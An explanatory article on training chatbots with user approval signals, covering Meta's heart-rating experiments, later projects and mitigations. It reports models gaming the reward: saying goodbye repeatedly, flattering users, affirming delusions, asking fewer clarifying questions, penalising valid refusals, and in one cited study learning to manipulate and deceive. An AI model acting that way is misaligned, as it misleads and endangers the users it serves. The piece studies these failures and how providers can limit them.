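The model said goodbye more often because people tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Researchers call this reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

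The goodbyes were easy to notice, but they probably explain little of the increase in hearts. If the extra goodbyes were twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, they would account for only about 2 of the 28 percentage points. The more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues also observed may have mattered much more. This tone would be harder to identify as a fault, because some users prefer a cheerful chatbot.

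Training on approval can also make a model less safe. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even a correct one, so the reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped. Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety score to counteract this, but both versions trained on hearts still became somewhat less safe.

Meta decided against using ratings as a direct reward in a later project. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports that users often give no rating when a chatbot asks a clarifying question, but press thumbs-up once it answers. A model trained on those ratings learns to give long answers instead of asking questions. That could be dangerous for someone asking about painkillers, because a safe dose may depend on a liver condition the chatbot hasn't asked about.

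The project found other biases too. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the reward model could predict a rating from the kind of conversation without evaluating the answer. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. As in the study of hearts, people tended to give a thumbs-up at the end, when flattery was common.

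Researchers had warned about more serious effects before the ChatGPT update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) found that, in simulated experiments, models trained on user feedback learned to manipulate and deceive. The researchers let the models reason in a hidden space before answering. Some of this reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often it justified whatever the training had rewarded.

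Simulated users can't show how often this would happen with real ones. The ChatGPT update five months later made the general concern much more credible, though OpenAI described flattery and harmful validation, not strategic manipulation.

*Position* (2026), which calls for models that serve people's well-being, explains how flattery can become dangerous. A model that people reward for being supportive may stop distinguishing between comforting someone and agreeing with them. In conversations with people who were developing delusions, chatbots kept affirming the user's interpretation even when the user expressed fear or doubt, and someone in that state might well give such replies a thumbs-up.

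Dropping user ratings wouldn't fully remove the bias toward agreeable answers, because paid annotators can prefer them too. But providers can instruct annotators to mark down false reassurance, whereas users rate answers without such instructions.

### Limiting the harm from bad feedback

Even honest users can teach a model to flatter them, and hostile users can distort training by sending misleading feedback. Providers have several ways to limit both problems.

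Providers can give ratings less weight. In Meta's experiment, tripling the weight on hearts roughly tripled the increase in hearts but quadrupled the loss of helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only for answers with a high helpfulness score. In the invented example of honest and flattering answers, a minimum quality score of 0.8 would exclude the flattering answer however many people liked it. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a more cautious method that uses predicted ratings only as additional scores for ranking candidate answers.

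Ratings can also help a provider compare models without being part of the reward. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot, the average predicted chance of a heart correlated at 0.95 with changes in the hearts users gave. Meta could therefore predict before release whether people would like a new version less. However, none of those versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, and a score may become a less reliable guide to what people want once a company trains a model to raise it.

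Human review works well for detailed reports but can't cover every rating. Reviewing a million ratings at ten seconds each would take almost 2,800 hours. Staff could review a random sample and look more closely at ratings on medical advice, self-harm and refusals, where approval is a particularly poor guide to safety. They could also treat a thumbs-down mainly as a reason to investigate. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up may only mean that the user enjoyed the answer.

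Limiting how many ratings from each account enter training would prevent a few people from having too much influence. If a provider had trained on the hospital doctors' comments about their AI scribe, a limit of ten per doctor would have cut the most active doctor's 151 comments to ten. The limit shouldn't apply to reports that staff read individually, because that doctor may have found 151 real errors.

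Privacy protections make per-account limits on ratings harder to apply. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it, so it would have to count each account's ratings before that step or attach a random code that links ratings from the same account without revealing the user.
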